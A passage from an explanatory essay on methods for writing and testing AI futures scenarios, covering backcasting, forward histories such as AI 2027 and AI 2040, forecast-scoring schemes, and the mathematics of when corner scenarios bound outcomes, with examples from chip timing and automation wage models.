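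The main branch points are in 2030 and 2032. If one developer automates its research and keeps the method secret for three months, it gains the equivalent of two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and the world may be heading toward the corner with a single dominant developer. If governments fail to agree on a cap, the leader can keep buying. To check the history's starting point, the team would look up the largest developer's actual share in 2026, how long rivals have recently taken to match a new system, and who can buy advanced chips. If rivals have been taking six months, the team must explain what shortens that to weeks within four years.

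### When nobody wants the end state

John Robinson introduced the term "backcasting" in 1982, in work on energy policy. According to Geurs and van Wee, he was concerned with how to attain desirable futures, not which futures were likely. The analyst works back from a desired end point to find out whether it is physically feasible and what policies would be needed to reach it. In *Futures under glass*, Robinson (1990) proposed the method for changes over 20 to 100 years, with environment and development problems in mind.

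Backcasters have also worked backwards from unwelcome futures. Kok et al. (2011) note that backcasting scenarios tend to be either desirable and optimistic or undesirable and pessimistic. An extreme corner may be neither. For example, few people would campaign for or against the corner with slow progress and many developers.

If people want the end state, that desire can explain many of the steps toward it. A government committed to clean energy, for example, closes coal plants to meet that commitment. If nobody is aiming at the end state, each actor needs its own reason to act, based on what it knew at the time. In the worked example, governments cap shares because each fears that another country's developer will win, not because they want 20 developers in 2040. A writer who knows the ending can easily forget this and have people act as if they knew the ending too.

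A single good backcast is very useful to someone who wants to reach a future, because they need only one route that works. Preventing a future means blocking every route, and a single backcast may lead people to guard the wrong one. For example, a ban on mergers would do little against a company that got its 95 percent by outbidding everyone for chips.

### Adding real history

On 12 June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute held a one-day workshop in Washington that combined backcasting with economic history. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for working backwards: possible paths multiply quickly when people think forward from the present, and people tend to stay too close to current conditions. The organisers hoped history would keep the discussion realistic while reminding participants how different the world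 can become.

The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection with the organisers. They split into two groups, each with a different account of a flourishing world in 2045. In Rising Choir, an open-source AI tool collects and combines the opinions of billions of people, who govern themselves by direct democracy. In The Singularis, AI-enhanced and unenhanced humans live in harmony, and people work ten hours a week.

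Each group imagined it had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how this surprising future came about. After an hour, a journalist interviewed a representative of each group as if promoting the book. Over lunch, the organisers presented three historical cases: machines that displaced workers, the booms and busts that came with technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The groups then revised their histories.

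In the morning, the Rising Choir group spent much of its time disputing the end state. It doubted that a radically decentralised process could produce such a tool, and pointed out that TikTok, which also shapes opinion without centrally directing what people say, belongs to one company. The Singularis group did find a route. Patients with chronic illnesses would demand AI implants as treatment, regulators would approve them, and the treatments would gradually become enhancements for healthy people.

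The afternoon discussions were broader. The Rising Choir group talked about institutions built for the twentieth century, growing distrust of central authority, and historical examples of people managing complex affairs without a state. It also suggested a missing step, in which a political or economic shock might provoke a backlash, bring new values to the fore and lead people to use technology for highly decentralised government. The group added that the same shock could have a much worse outcome. The Singularis group discussed regulation and investment, including the government's shortage of AI expertise.

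Lempert and colleagues think the historical cases helped cause this shift, but the workshop can't establish that. Every group heard the history, and by the afternoon every participant had also spent a morning on the problem and eaten lunch with the other group. People might well stop disputing a scenario and start using it after a few hours anyway. The organisers did no formal evaluation and suggest that future workshops compare groups with and without the historical cases. They also recommend letting participants create their own end states, which might have saved the Rising Choir group some time that morning.

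### Writing forwards

The best-known recent histories of advanced AI are written forwards instead. Daniel Kokotajlo published one of these, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021. He got many things wrong, but more than a year before ChatGPT he predicted that models would reason in written steps, that developers would improve performance by using more computing power on each answer, that training runs would cost $100 million, and that governments would impose sweeping controls on AI chip exports. This assessment comes from Kokotajlo and his later co-authors, who had an interest in a good result, but the predictions were specific enough for anyone to check.

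Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a more laborious version of the same approach in *AI 2027*. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then each later period until they reached an ending. Then they discarded it all and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. They say they aimed for predictive accuracy and weren't trying to reach any particular ending.

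That first ending was a race that humanity loses. The writers then added a second branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They wrote this branch forwards, but they had chosen its outcome, at least in outline, before they started. Anyone who rewrites a forward history also knows how the previous draft ended, so writing forwards differs from backcasting only in degree.

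A forward history that follows the most likely course also differs from a middle-of-the-range forecast. *AI 2027* has AGI arrive in 2027 because that was the writers' single most likely year. Their median dates, by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later, as happens whenever a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Many readers missed this difference, so the writers later added a note to explain it.

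In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a history of a path it recommends, called Plan A. In this history, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They delay it until 2040, make AI research public, and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The group doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan, but it presents what happens after adoption as a prediction. Its approach is close to Robinson's purpose, since the group starts from a future it wants and asks what policies would lead there, although it tells the story forwards.

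The plan spreads control among many companies by holding progress back for a decade, which gives companies that are behind time to catch up. The corner scenario in the worked example has to achieve the same spread at full speed, without that extra time.

The AI Futures Project recommends writing such histories to test policies, a practice it calls scenario scrutiny. People who try to write a detailed, plausible story in which a proposal succeeds often find that the proposal is less likely to work, or has worse side effects, than they thought. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced the plan in a blog post, also titled *AI 2040*, and one reader soon applied the same test to it. Because the plan gave specific years and decisions, the reader could object that politicians would have to accept the writers' view of AI and China by 2028, and that the scenario leaves out an obvious alternative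 in which the American government takes over the AI companies.

### Shared openings and two endings

The Centre for Future Generations wrote its storylines forwards, in dated periods from mid-2025, so they are not strict backcasts. However, it chose the combinations of factors first, so it knew roughly where each story was going. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) give each scenario a list of baseline assumptions, a shared opening and two endings.

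The Plateau has a clear branch point. By early 2027, progress has slowed and investors are losing interest. The leading company makes a last attempt, a training run that uses five times as much computing power as any public model. In one ending the run disappoints, the boom collapses, and people get steady use out of cheap, modest AI. In the other it succeeds. Four months later a competitor releases a similar system for anyone to download, and by December hackers have removed its safeguards.

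A single event that could go either way is useful to a policymaker, who can watch for it and prepare for both results. But the second ending departs from the future that the Centre chose. The baseline assumptions for The Plateau include a hard ceiling on capabilities and AI agents that can't manage long, complex tasks, whereas the successful training run produces an agent that works reliably for long periods. This couldn't happen in a strict backcast, because the writer keeps the end state fixed and adjusts everything else.

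In Big AI, where three American companies come to dominate the market, the two endings differ more in emphasis. One is about workers being replaced, and the other is about companies threatening to withdraw their services from governments that regulate them. No event separates the two, and both could easily happen in the same world. Nobody could tell in 2027 which ending was under way, so a reader learns less about what to watch for.

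### What a history can test

Dates are often the easiest part of a history to test. In Rising Choir, the world economy grows twentyfold by 2045, which the workshop participants doubted. That requires growth of about 16 percent a year from 2025. If growth stays at 3 percent until 2035, it has to average 31 percent over the following decade. The scenario also has two humanoid robots for every person, or about 19 billion. If factories make a million in 2030, output has to rise by more than 90 percent every year to reach that total by the end of 2044, and they would make over nine billion in that last year. However clever AI turns out to be, the scenario needs to explain where the factories, metals and electricity come from.

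Such a test seldom proves that a future is impossible. *AI 2040* has the world economy growing about two-hundredfold in the 2030s alone, because robots build more robots. A reader who accepts that mechanism will find growth in Rising Choir rather slow, but Rising Choir also rules out AGI, which makes such rapid growth harder to justify. The arithmetic shows how much change a history requires, and the writer then has to supply a cause large enough to produce it.

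A history can also suggest early signs of the future it leads to, but they are useful only if they would look different on the way to another future. Rapid progress in 2028 fits both corners with fast progress, so it doesn't help distinguish between them. The time rivals take to match the leader's latest system is a much better sign. If that lag shrank from months to weeks, it would point to a future with many developers, while a growing lag would point to a single dominant developer.

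Even a careful history can't establish the probability of its end state. If a story has eight steps, each with an 80 percent chance given the steps before it, the whole story has only a 17 percent chance (0.8⁸), though readers may find it more convincing with every added detail. The end state could still be quite likely, because other stories may lead to it. If eleven routes lead there, each with a 2 percent chance and no overlap between them, the end state has a 22 percent chance. Working backwards doesn't remove this problem, because the number of possible paths also grows with each step back, and the writer follows only one.

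### Scoring a history before the outcome is known

Learning in 2040 whether a history was any good is little help to someone deciding what to do now. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a substitute called Reciprocal Scoring. Organisers divide forecasters with good records into two teams, and each forecaster tries to predict the other team's median answer. Forecasters get their scores within days, even on questions about 2040 or questions that nobody can ever settle.

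There is some evidence that this works on ordinary questions. In an experiment in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), people randomly assigned to predict other forecasters' answers were as accurate as people scored against real outcomes. Both groups were more accurate than a control group that wasn't held accountable for accuracy. In a second study, highly accurate forecasters used the method to rank 13 American policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths.

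Forecasters could game the system by all giving the same lazy answer, such as zero. Karger and colleagues show that this stops working if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will do honest work and expects honest work to lead to the same answer. The second condition is hard to meet for AI, since the two sides in the existential risk tournament remained far apart. The system can also reward shared errors. Superforecasters gave AI's gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad a chance of only about 2 percent. Under Reciprocal Scoring, someone who privately thought the chance was 30 percent, but knew what the others would say, would have scored better by answering 2 percent.

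The 2022 proposal also includes a way to choose early signs. A team arranges questions in a *conditional tree*, in which the answer to an earlier question changes the forecasts for later ones. To judge whether an early event *A* is a good sign of a later outcome *X*, the organisers collect forecasts of *X* with and without *A* and calculate

Evidence Ratio = |mean *p*(*X* given *A*) − mean *p*(*X* given not *A*)| ÷ (*ε* + *s*),

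where *s* is the average standard deviation of the forecasts in the two cases and *ε* is a small constant. In one illustration, forecasters give a 45 percent chance of annual world growth above 15 percent by 2045 if AI does well on a programming test by 2030, and 10 percent if it doesn't. With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in each case, the ratio would be about 3.5. If *A* is the Red Sox winning the World Series, the ratio is close to zero.

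A scenario team could apply this to the branch points in a backcast. In the worked example, *A* might be that rivals match the leader's new systems within two months by the end of 2028, and *X* that no developer holds more than 5 percent of computing power in 2040. But the ratio has no term for how likely *A* is, so an event that almost certainly won't happen can score very well. Karger and colleagues therefore advise teams to look for events that are both informative and reasonably likely.

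McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried the technique on AI risk in *Conditional Trees* (2024). The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of follow-up questions on a public forecasting site. The final question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, and the study identified four nearer-term questions as the most informative. Nobody yet knows the answer to the final question, so "informative" can only mean that the nearer-term answers would change forecasters' minds, not that their forecasts would become more accurate.

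Another part of the 2022 proposal comes closer to scoring a history against real events. Forecasters estimate the chance of a near-term event, read an explanation and then revise their estimates. Once the outcome is known, the explanation is scored by how much it reduced their squared error. If a reader moves from 20 to 50 percent and the event happens, the error falls from 0.64 to 0.25, a gain of 0.39. If it doesn't happen, the error rises from 0.04 to 0.25, a loss of 0.21. A team could test a history of 2040 this way after a year or two, by checking whether people who read it became better at forecasting 2027 and 2028.

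Such a test would be worth running, but it covers only the early steps, and a history that is right about 2028 can still be wrong about everything after it. The only check on the later steps is what forecasters think of one another's opinions. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect a shared misconception, and that their estimates of how much the whole programme would improve decisions are guesswork.

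## When do the corner cases contain every outcome in between?

A combination of driver values in the interior could produce a higher or lower outcome than any of the corners, however well a team writes the corners' histories. This provably cannot happen if, roughly, every combination of driver values is possible, no driver's effect reverses direction, and the team looks at all the corners. The British government's scenario sets and the one from the Centre for Future Generations fail the last condition because each has only five scenarios.

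### The theorem and its proof

Give each driver a scale on which its low endpoint is 0 and its high endpoint is 1. Then make two assumptions:

1. The drivers can vary independently, so every combination of values between the endpoints is possible.
2. If one driver moves from 0 to 1 while the others stay fixed, the outcome never reverses direction. It may rise or fall, and it may stay level for part of the way, but it can't do some of each.

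It follows that the highest and lowest outcomes in the whole driver space occur at corners.

To prove this, we start from any combination and move the drivers one at a time. If the outcome rises with the first driver, we move that driver up to 1, and if the outcome falls, we move it down to 0. Either way, the outcome is at least as high as before. We then do the same with each remaining driver, always continuing from the new position. After *n* moves, every driver is at an endpoint, so we have reached a corner where the outcome is at least as high as at the start. Starting again from the original combination and choosing the opposite endpoint at each step leads to a corner where the outcome is at least as low. The outcome of every combination therefore lies between the outcomes at two corners.

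For example, suppose the outcome is *x* + *y* − 3*xy* and the walk starts at *x* = 0.5, *y* = 0.2, where the outcome is 0.4. When *y* is 0.2, the outcome rises with *x*, so moving *x* to 1 raises the outcome to 0.6. When *x* is 1, the outcome falls as *y* rises, so moving *y* to 0 raises the outcome to 1.

Interaction between drivers can't by itself stop a full set of corners from containing every outcome in between. The direction is rechecked at every step of the walk, so one driver's direction can depend on where the others are. For example, the theorem would still hold if faster progress raised wages in a world with many developers and lowered them in a world with one.

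The independence assumption is also weaker than it sounds. Drivers can be strongly correlated, so that some combinations are very unlikely, as long as none is impossible.

*Using Gradual Numbers to Analyze Non-Monotonic Functions of Fuzzy Intervals* (Untiedt and Lodwick, 2007) states the theorem with the further condition that the outcome is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. The walk doesn't need that condition. An outcome may jump, for example when a treaty collapses, as long as it doesn't jump up at one value of a driver and come down at another.

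Bounding can fail in four ways: the team omits corners, a driver's effect reverses, the drivers constrain one another, or reality goes outside the driver space because the team left out a driver or set an endpoint too close. Three small functions illustrate the first three:

| Outcome | *x* = 0, *y* = 0 | *x* = 1, *y* = 0 | *x* = 0, *y* = 1 | *x* = 1, *y* = 1 | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
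| *x* + *y* − 3*xy* | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |
| 4*x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *y*) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| *xy*, where *x* + *y* can't exceed 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | impossible | 0 to 0.36 |

### Omitted corners

In *x* + *y* − 3*xy*, the outcome rises with *x* when *y* is below one third and falls with *x* when *y* is above it. The same is true with *x* and *y* swapped. Each driver's effect therefore keeps the same direction while the other driver stays fixed, so the four corners give the correct range of −1 to 1.

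A team short of time might write only two scenarios, "all low" and "all high". Their outcomes are 0 and −1, so the team would conclude that the outcome can't be positive. It would miss the value of 1 at both mixed corners, as well as the positive outcomes in some moderate futures. If both drivers rise together from 0, the outcome climbs to 1/3 at *x* = *y* = 1/3 before it falls to −1. A team that looked only at such futures would think it had found a non-monotone effect, even though each driver's effect is monotone when the other is held fixed.

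Not every interaction causes this trouble. *Latin square and related designs*, part of a statistics handbook from NIST, the American standards institute, gives an example with a production tool. Engineers set the tool's pressure, table speed and down force each to low or high, ran all eight combinations twice, and measured how uniform the product was. The average result was −2 with everything low and 5.5 with everything high, and the six mixed corners fell between −0.5 and 2.5. The factors clearly interacted, since raising the pressure added 1.5 when the other two were low and 4.5 when both were high. But raising any of the three always increased the result, so "all low" and "all high" contained the other six corners.

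Chip designers have encountered the harmful kind of interaction. A signal on a chip passes through a chain of logic gates, and its delay depends on their supply voltages. Kouroussis, Ahmadi and Najm (2006), in *Voltage-Aware Static Timing Analysis*, explain that designers traditionally checked timing with the supply voltages all low or all high. This can miss the longest delay, because a voltage mismatch between neighbouring gates may slow the signal more.

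Their simplest case is an inverter, a gate that turns a high signal into a low one and vice versa. When its output is falling, the inverter is slowest if its own supply voltage is at the top of the allowed range and the incoming high signal is at the bottom. The preceding gate's supply sets the voltage of that signal, so the worst case has the inverter's supply high and the preceding gate's supply low.

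Kouroussis and colleagues also checked the condition that ensures the corners contain every outcome in between. They worked out how the inverter's delay responds to each voltage and found that raising a given voltage always moved the delay in the same direction over the whole allowed range. Scenario teams seldom have an equation they could check this way.

If a team knows which way every driver pushes the outcome, and those directions never change, it needs only two corners: one with every driver at its worst endpoint and one with every driver at its best. If *k* of the drivers might push either way, depending on the others, the team can find the highest outcome by setting the remaining drivers to their best endpoints and trying all 2ᵏ combinations of the uncertain ones. It needs another 2ᵏ corners for the lowest outcome, with the remaining drivers at their worst. With five drivers, two of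 them uncertain, the team tries eight corners instead of all 32.

By this count, five scenarios are sure to bound an outcome only if at most one driver's direction is in doubt and the team picks the right corners for that outcome. A second outcome may need different corners, because the worst corner for wages may not be the worst for catastrophe. The finished British scenarios aren't corners, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they bound any outcome.

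Special structure can further reduce the number of corners to check. *Bounds on the determinant of an exponential matrix* (2026) is about functions that are convex (they curve upwards like a bowl) and symmetric (swapping the values of two variables doesn't change the result). It shows that for nine variables, if each range starts where the previous one ends, ten of the 512 corners are enough to find the maximum. But there is no reason to expect the pace of AI progress and the concentration of control to be interchangeable, so this result is unlikely to apply to them.

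There is no known general shortcut for finding the most extreme corner. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) studies functions that are linear in each variable when the others are fixed. Their extremes always lie at corners, but deciding whether any corner reaches a given level is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every such problem as the number of variables grows. A computer with a formula can easily try 512 corners, but this is harder for a team that has to write a history or consult experts about each one.

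Engineers also omit corners, since NIST considers a full set inefficient for five or more factors. But they choose which corners to run using a mathematical plan whose assumptions they know. For example, the commonly used Plackett–Burman designs assume that interactions between factors are negligible compared with the effects of the few most important factors. A scenario team that picks five corners for their variety doesn't state such an assumption, so its readers can't tell which interactions the set could hide.

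### Effects that reverse

The function 4*x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *y*) is 0 at every corner, but it is 2 at *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 1. A team that carefully developed only the four corners would wrongly report that the outcome was certain to be 0 and that neither driver affected it.

The cause is the factor *x*(1 − *x*), which Untiedt and Lodwick themselves use as an example of failure. It is 0 at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, and 1/4 at *x* = 0.5. In the walk to a corner, moving *x* from 0.5 to either endpoint lowers the outcome, so the proof fails at the first step.

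The opening example, in which two evenly matched developers were more dangerous than either many or one, has the same shape. It also contained an interaction, because going from many developers to one raised the risk when progress was slow and reduced it when progress was fast. The corners failed to bound the risk because it peaked at an intermediate level of concentration, not because of the interaction.

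A reversal may affect only one bound. The corners can miss the highest value of an outcome that rises and then falls, or the lowest value of one that falls and then rises. In the second case, the highest value is still at an end. The function 1 − 4*x*(1 − *x*), for example, is 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle. A team that cares only about the greatest possible risk can therefore ignore dips in the risk and look for humps. For wages, it should look for dips, because the danger is a low value that the corners miss.

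A reversal may also be too small to matter. Suppose a driver with a slight hump adds at most 0.1 to an outcome that the other drivers can move by 5. The corners may then understate the maximum by 0.1. The error depends on how far the outcome rises above the higher of its values at the driver's two endpoints, which the theorem can't be used to estimate. The rise can be large in some economic models of automation, where wages climb well above their starting level before falling as machines take over more tasks.

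### Drivers that constrain one another

Suppose a government gives two programmes shares *x* and *y* of their ideal budgets. Each programme is useless without the other, so the benefit is *xy*. The government can't afford *x* + *y* above 1.2, so the corner where both are 1 is impossible, and a consistency check would rightly discard it. The other three corners all have a benefit of 0. Yet the government could give each programme 0.6 of its ideal budget and get a benefit of 0.36.

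The unconstrained function satisfies the theorem, since *xy* never falls as either driver rises. The proof fails once the budget applies. At *x* = *y* = 0.6, the walk would raise *x* to 1, but there isn't enough money for that without lowering *y*.

Adding the corners of the reduced space doesn't solve the problem. Cutting off the impossible part of the square creates two new corners, at *x* = 1, *y* = 0.2 and at *x* = 0.2, *y* = 1, and the benefit at each is only 0.2. Along the slanted edge between them, more of *x* means less of *y*, and the benefit is *x*(1.2 − *x*), which peaks at 0.36 when *x* = 0.6.

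Keeping the impossible corner would have given an upper bound of 1, which is much too high, but no possible future exceeds it. A consistency check can therefore replace a bound that is too wide with one that is false, because it removes the only scenario that represented the outcomes near that corner. To keep a valid bound, forecasters would have to replace the corner with the most extreme combination that is still possible.

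But a bound that ignores constraints can be too wide to be useful. Untiedt and Lodwick give the extreme case of *x* − *x*, with *x* between 0 and 1. Treating the two appearances of *x* as separate variables gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Scenario makers could make a similar mistake if they treated American progress and Chinese progress as separate drivers when both mostly depend on the same published research. Their corners would exaggerate how far apart the two countries could get.

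Kouroussis and colleagues faced this problem too. Gates on a chip draw power from one grid, so their voltages aren't fully independent. They first calculate the longest delay for each path as if the voltages were independent. Then, starting with the slowest path, they recalculate each path's longest delay given the grid. They stop when a corrected delay is longer than the uncorrected delay of the next path.

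Suppose three paths have uncorrected delays of 10, 9 and 7. Correcting the slowest lowers its delay to 8, so the second path, at 9, might still be worse. If the second path's corrected delay is 8.5, the search can stop, because the third path can't exceed 7. A scenario team could work in the same order, starting with the bound that ignores all constraints and then studying only the worst cases closely enough to learn how near the world could get to them.

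### Drivers left out and endpoints set too close

The theorem covers only the driver space that the team has drawn. In the function 4*x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *y*), suppose the team never thought of *y*, which happened to be 0 at the time. Even if it studied every value of *x*, it would find a maximum of 1. If *y* later rose to 1, the maximum would double. Or suppose the team included *y* but wrongly believed it couldn't go above 1. It would find a maximum of 2, but if *y* reached 1.5, the maximum would be 2.5.

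An endpoint set too close can also hide a reversal. The function 4*x*(1 − *x*) rises as *x* goes from 0 to 0.5 and falls after that, so a team that considers only values up to 0.5 would reasonably think that more of *x* means more of the outcome.

NIST says that a model of an experiment may be good enough without curved terms if the results show no sign of curvature and the experiment included the limits of the available settings. Unlike an engineer, who can read those limits off the machine, a forecaster has to guess them. The existential risk tournament showed how easily AI can pass an endpoint that skilled forecasters would have considered distant.

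An outcome can stay within its bounds even if a driver passes its endpoint, because reaching a bound usually takes several drivers at their worst endpoints together. If the outcome is the sum of five drivers that are each expected to fall between 0 and 1, the corners allow totals from 0 to 5. If one driver reached 1.3 while the others were at 0.5, the total would be 3.3, well within that range. An overshoot is most likely to push the outcome out of bounds when one driver dominates it, as the pace of progress may do for AI.

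Calculations within the driver space cannot show that a driver is missing or that an endpoint is not extreme enough. A team has to check for these errors in other ways, such as asking outsiders what could make all its scenarios wrong.

### The vertex method

Engineers and mathematicians have studied these corner calculations since at least the 1980s, under the name "vertex method". Dong and Shah (1987) developed the method for fuzzy variables in *Vertex method for computing functions of fuzzy variables*. A *fuzzy variable* gives each value a degree of possibility between 0 and 1, so values near the edge of its range can be only somewhat possible, whereas an ordinary range treats every value as either possible or impossible.

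To apply the method, the forecaster chooses a level, such as 0.5, and keeps the values of each variable whose degree of possibility is at least that high. These values form an ordinary range, and the ranges of all n variables together form a box with 2ⁿ corners. The forecaster calculates the result at each corner and records the lowest and highest. Repeating this at other levels and stacking the resulting ranges gives a fuzzy version of the result.

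In an example from Untiedt and Lodwick, the range of *x* is 0.25 to 0.75 at level 0.5 and the single value 0.5 at level 1. For *x*², the method is exact, giving 0.0625 to 0.5625 at level 0.5. For *x*(1 − *x*), both ends of the range give 0.1875, so the method returns only that number, although the true result can be anything from 0.1875 to 0.25. The method makes the same error at every level below 1.

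Scenario makers could borrow the idea of nested ranges without the rest of the theory. A team might set three pairs of endpoints for each driver, with a 25, 10 and 2 percent chance of passing each one, and calculate the outcomes at each set of corners. If the range of outcomes hardly grows from the innermost set to the outermost, the exact position of the endpoints doesn't matter much. If it grows quickly, the team knows that its conclusions depend on how far it was willing to go. (These would be probabilities, which aren't the same thing as degrees of possibility, but the procedure is the same.)

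Later work has relaxed the method's conditions. *Interactive fuzzy variables and fuzzy decisions* (1989) extends it to variables that constrain one another. *Approximating α-cuts with the vertex method* (Otto, Lewis and Antonsson, 1993) gives conditions more general than the requirement that the result never reverses direction as any one variable increases.

When an outcome changes direction as a driver increases, one suggestion, which goes back to Dong and Shah, is to check the function's peaks and troughs as well as the corners. *An Analytical Approach to Evaluating Bivariate Functions* (2014) warns that this is not enough. For example, it fails for the function 4*x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *y*). At a peak inside the square, a small change in either driver would make no difference to the outcome. Here, a small change in *x* makes no difference only at *x* = 0.5, where the outcome still rises with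 *y*. The maximum is therefore on an edge, at *x* = 0.5 and the highest value of *y*.

Untiedt and Lodwick treat finding such points as an optimisation problem. Their candidates are combinations in which each variable is either at a level where small changes make no difference or at an endpoint. This method correctly picks out *x* = 0.5, *y* = 1. The amount of work is unpredictable, because there may be fewer candidates than corners, many more, or in the worst case infinitely many. The method also needs a smooth function with a known formula, which a team working from expert opinion doesn't have.

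### Testing the centre

Experimenters can check for curvature with less effort by running a few trials with every factor at its middle setting. NIST compares the result at this *centre point* with the average result at the corners. If the two are about equal, the experiment gives no evidence of curvature.

The reason is that some functions inside a box are simply weighted averages of their corner values. *Time-Constrained Temporal Logic Control of Multi-Affine Systems* (2012) credits this result to Belta and Habets. It applies when the outcome follows a straight line in each driver while the others stay fixed. With two drivers,

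*f*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) *f*(0, 0) + *x*(1 − *y*) *f*(1, 0) + (1 − *x*)*y* *f*(0, 1) + *xy* *f*(1, 1).

The four weights are never negative and always add up to 1. At the centre, where *x* and *y* are both 0.5, each weight is a quarter, so the centre value must equal the average of the corners. The function *x* + *y* − 3*xy* passes this test because both values are 0.25. For 4*x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *y*), the corners average 0 and the centre is 1.5, which reveals the hump but not its full height of 2. In the experiment on the production tool, the eight corner results average 0.875, so a centre result of 3, for example, would have been a clear sign of curvature.

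The test can't identify which factor is responsible for a curved effect, because the centre run moves every factor to the middle at once. NIST explains that such a design can detect curved effects but can't estimate each one separately.

Comparing the centre value with the average of the endpoints can also raise a false alarm, because a curve that never reverses direction stays between its endpoint values. For example, *x*² rises all the way from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1, so its endpoints bound it, but its centre value is 0.25 and the average of its endpoints is 0.5.

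More seriously, two reversals can cancel. The function 4*x*(1 − *x*) − 4*y*(1 − *y*) is 0 at all four corners and at the centre, so it passes the test. But it reaches 1 when *x* is 0.5 and *y* is 0 or 1, and −1 when *x* is 0 or 1 and *y* is 0.5.

For a scenario team, comparing a middle scenario with the highest and lowest corners is more useful than comparing it with the average. In the opening example, the chance of catastrophe was 10 percent at the worst corner. If experts put it at 12 percent in a scenario with moderate progress and two leading developers, that one scenario would disprove bounding. If they put it at 7 percent, the result would be consistent with bounding, but the chance with two developers and fast progress could still be 25 percent.

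Expert estimates are also noisy. Engineers can repeat a factory run to see how much the result varies by chance. A scenario team could ask several experts separately, but if their estimates for the centre range from 3 to 20 percent, an average slightly above the highest corner is weak evidence that the centre lies outside the corners' range.

Identifying the responsible driver takes more points, but not all 243 combinations of five drivers at three levels each. NIST describes a smaller design that adds two points per driver to the corners and the centre, which makes ten extra points for five drivers. In one version, each extra point has one driver at an end of its range and the others in the middle. If the outcome is higher at the centre than at either of a driver's two extra points, that driver is probably responsible.

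### Several outcomes at once

Even if the corners bound each of several outcomes, they may not bound combinations of those outcomes. Suppose that as automation spreads from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1, supporting displaced workers costs *x* trillion dollars a year. Tax revenue from AI is *x*² trillion, which grows slowly at first and then quickly. Both rise throughout, so the two endpoints bound each of them exactly, between 0 and 1 trillion.

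At *x* = 0 the government has no cost and no revenue, and at *x* = 1 the revenue covers the whole cost. A budget that can absorb a shortfall of 100 billion dollars is therefore sufficient at both ends. In between, the shortfall is *x* − *x*² trillion dollars, or *x*(1 − *x*), the same hump as before. It peaks at 250 billion dollars at *x* = 0.5, and the budget can't cover it when automation is between about 11 and 89 percent complete.

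Taking the worst value of each outcome separately overstates the worst case. A planner who combined the highest cost with the lowest revenue would prepare for a shortfall of a trillion dollars, four times the true maximum.

A stronger guarantee holds if each outcome follows a straight line as any one driver changes and the others stay fixed. All the joint results then lie in the *convex hull* of the corner results. *Analysis of parametric biological models with non-linear dynamics* (2012) uses this fact. With two outcomes plotted on a graph, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the corner points. The guarantee follows from the weighted average above, because the same weights apply to every outcome. The tax example breaks the condition because *x*² is curved. Its two endpoints lie on the straight line where cost and revenue are equal, and every future between them falls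 below that line.

A planner can avoid the problem by deciding in advance which combination would cause trouble and treating it as a separate outcome. Here, the planner would ask experts about the shortfall in each scenario, and then whether it could be worse somewhere between the scenarios. The experts may find the second question easier if they think about timing, such as whether workers would lose their jobs before the new tax revenue arrived.

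## Do the main drivers of AI's effects interact or reverse direction?

In formal models of AI's effects, drivers often interact and reverse direction. Economists and game theorists have modelled how automation affects wages, how growth affects the chance of a catastrophe, and how competition affects the care developers take. In each of the five main models described here, at least one driver has an effect that reverses between its endpoints. A full set of corner scenarios accounts for interactions, but it can miss the result of a reversal.

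### Wages and automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides human work into very small tasks, which vary in how much computing a machine needs to do them. In its model, machines can at any moment do every task below some level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one limits the value of the others.

Automation raises wages by putting plentiful machines to work on more tasks, which increases output and makes the remaining human work more valuable. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes labour less scarce and pushes wages down. The first effect is stronger early on and the second is stronger later.

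Let *p* be the share of tasks that machines can do and *K* the amount of capital per worker, measured so that one unit does as much work as one person. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. When σ is 0.5, the wage as a multiple of its level with no automation is

*w* = (1 − *p*)² ÷ [*p*²/*K* + (1 − *p*)²]²

until *p* reaches *K*/(1 + *K*). Beyond that point people and machines are interchangeable, and the wage is back at 1. If *K* is 1, the wage peaks 46 percent above its starting level when machines can do 29 percent of tasks, and the whole gain is gone at 50 percent.

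In a more dramatic example, Korinek and Suh set capital at ten units per worker and σ at 0.2, which makes tasks much harder to substitute for one another. The wage rises to almost seven times its starting level when machines can do about 82 percent of tasks, then falls by about 85 percent before they can do 91 percent.

If a team's two drivers were automation, ranging from 0 to 100 percent, and capital, ranging from 1 to 10 units, the wage would be the same at all four corners. With no automation, there is no work that machines can do, so extra capital is useless. With full automation, a worker earns the same as a machine, however many machines there are. The team would conclude that neither driver affects wages, although the wage can rise almost sevenfold between the corners.

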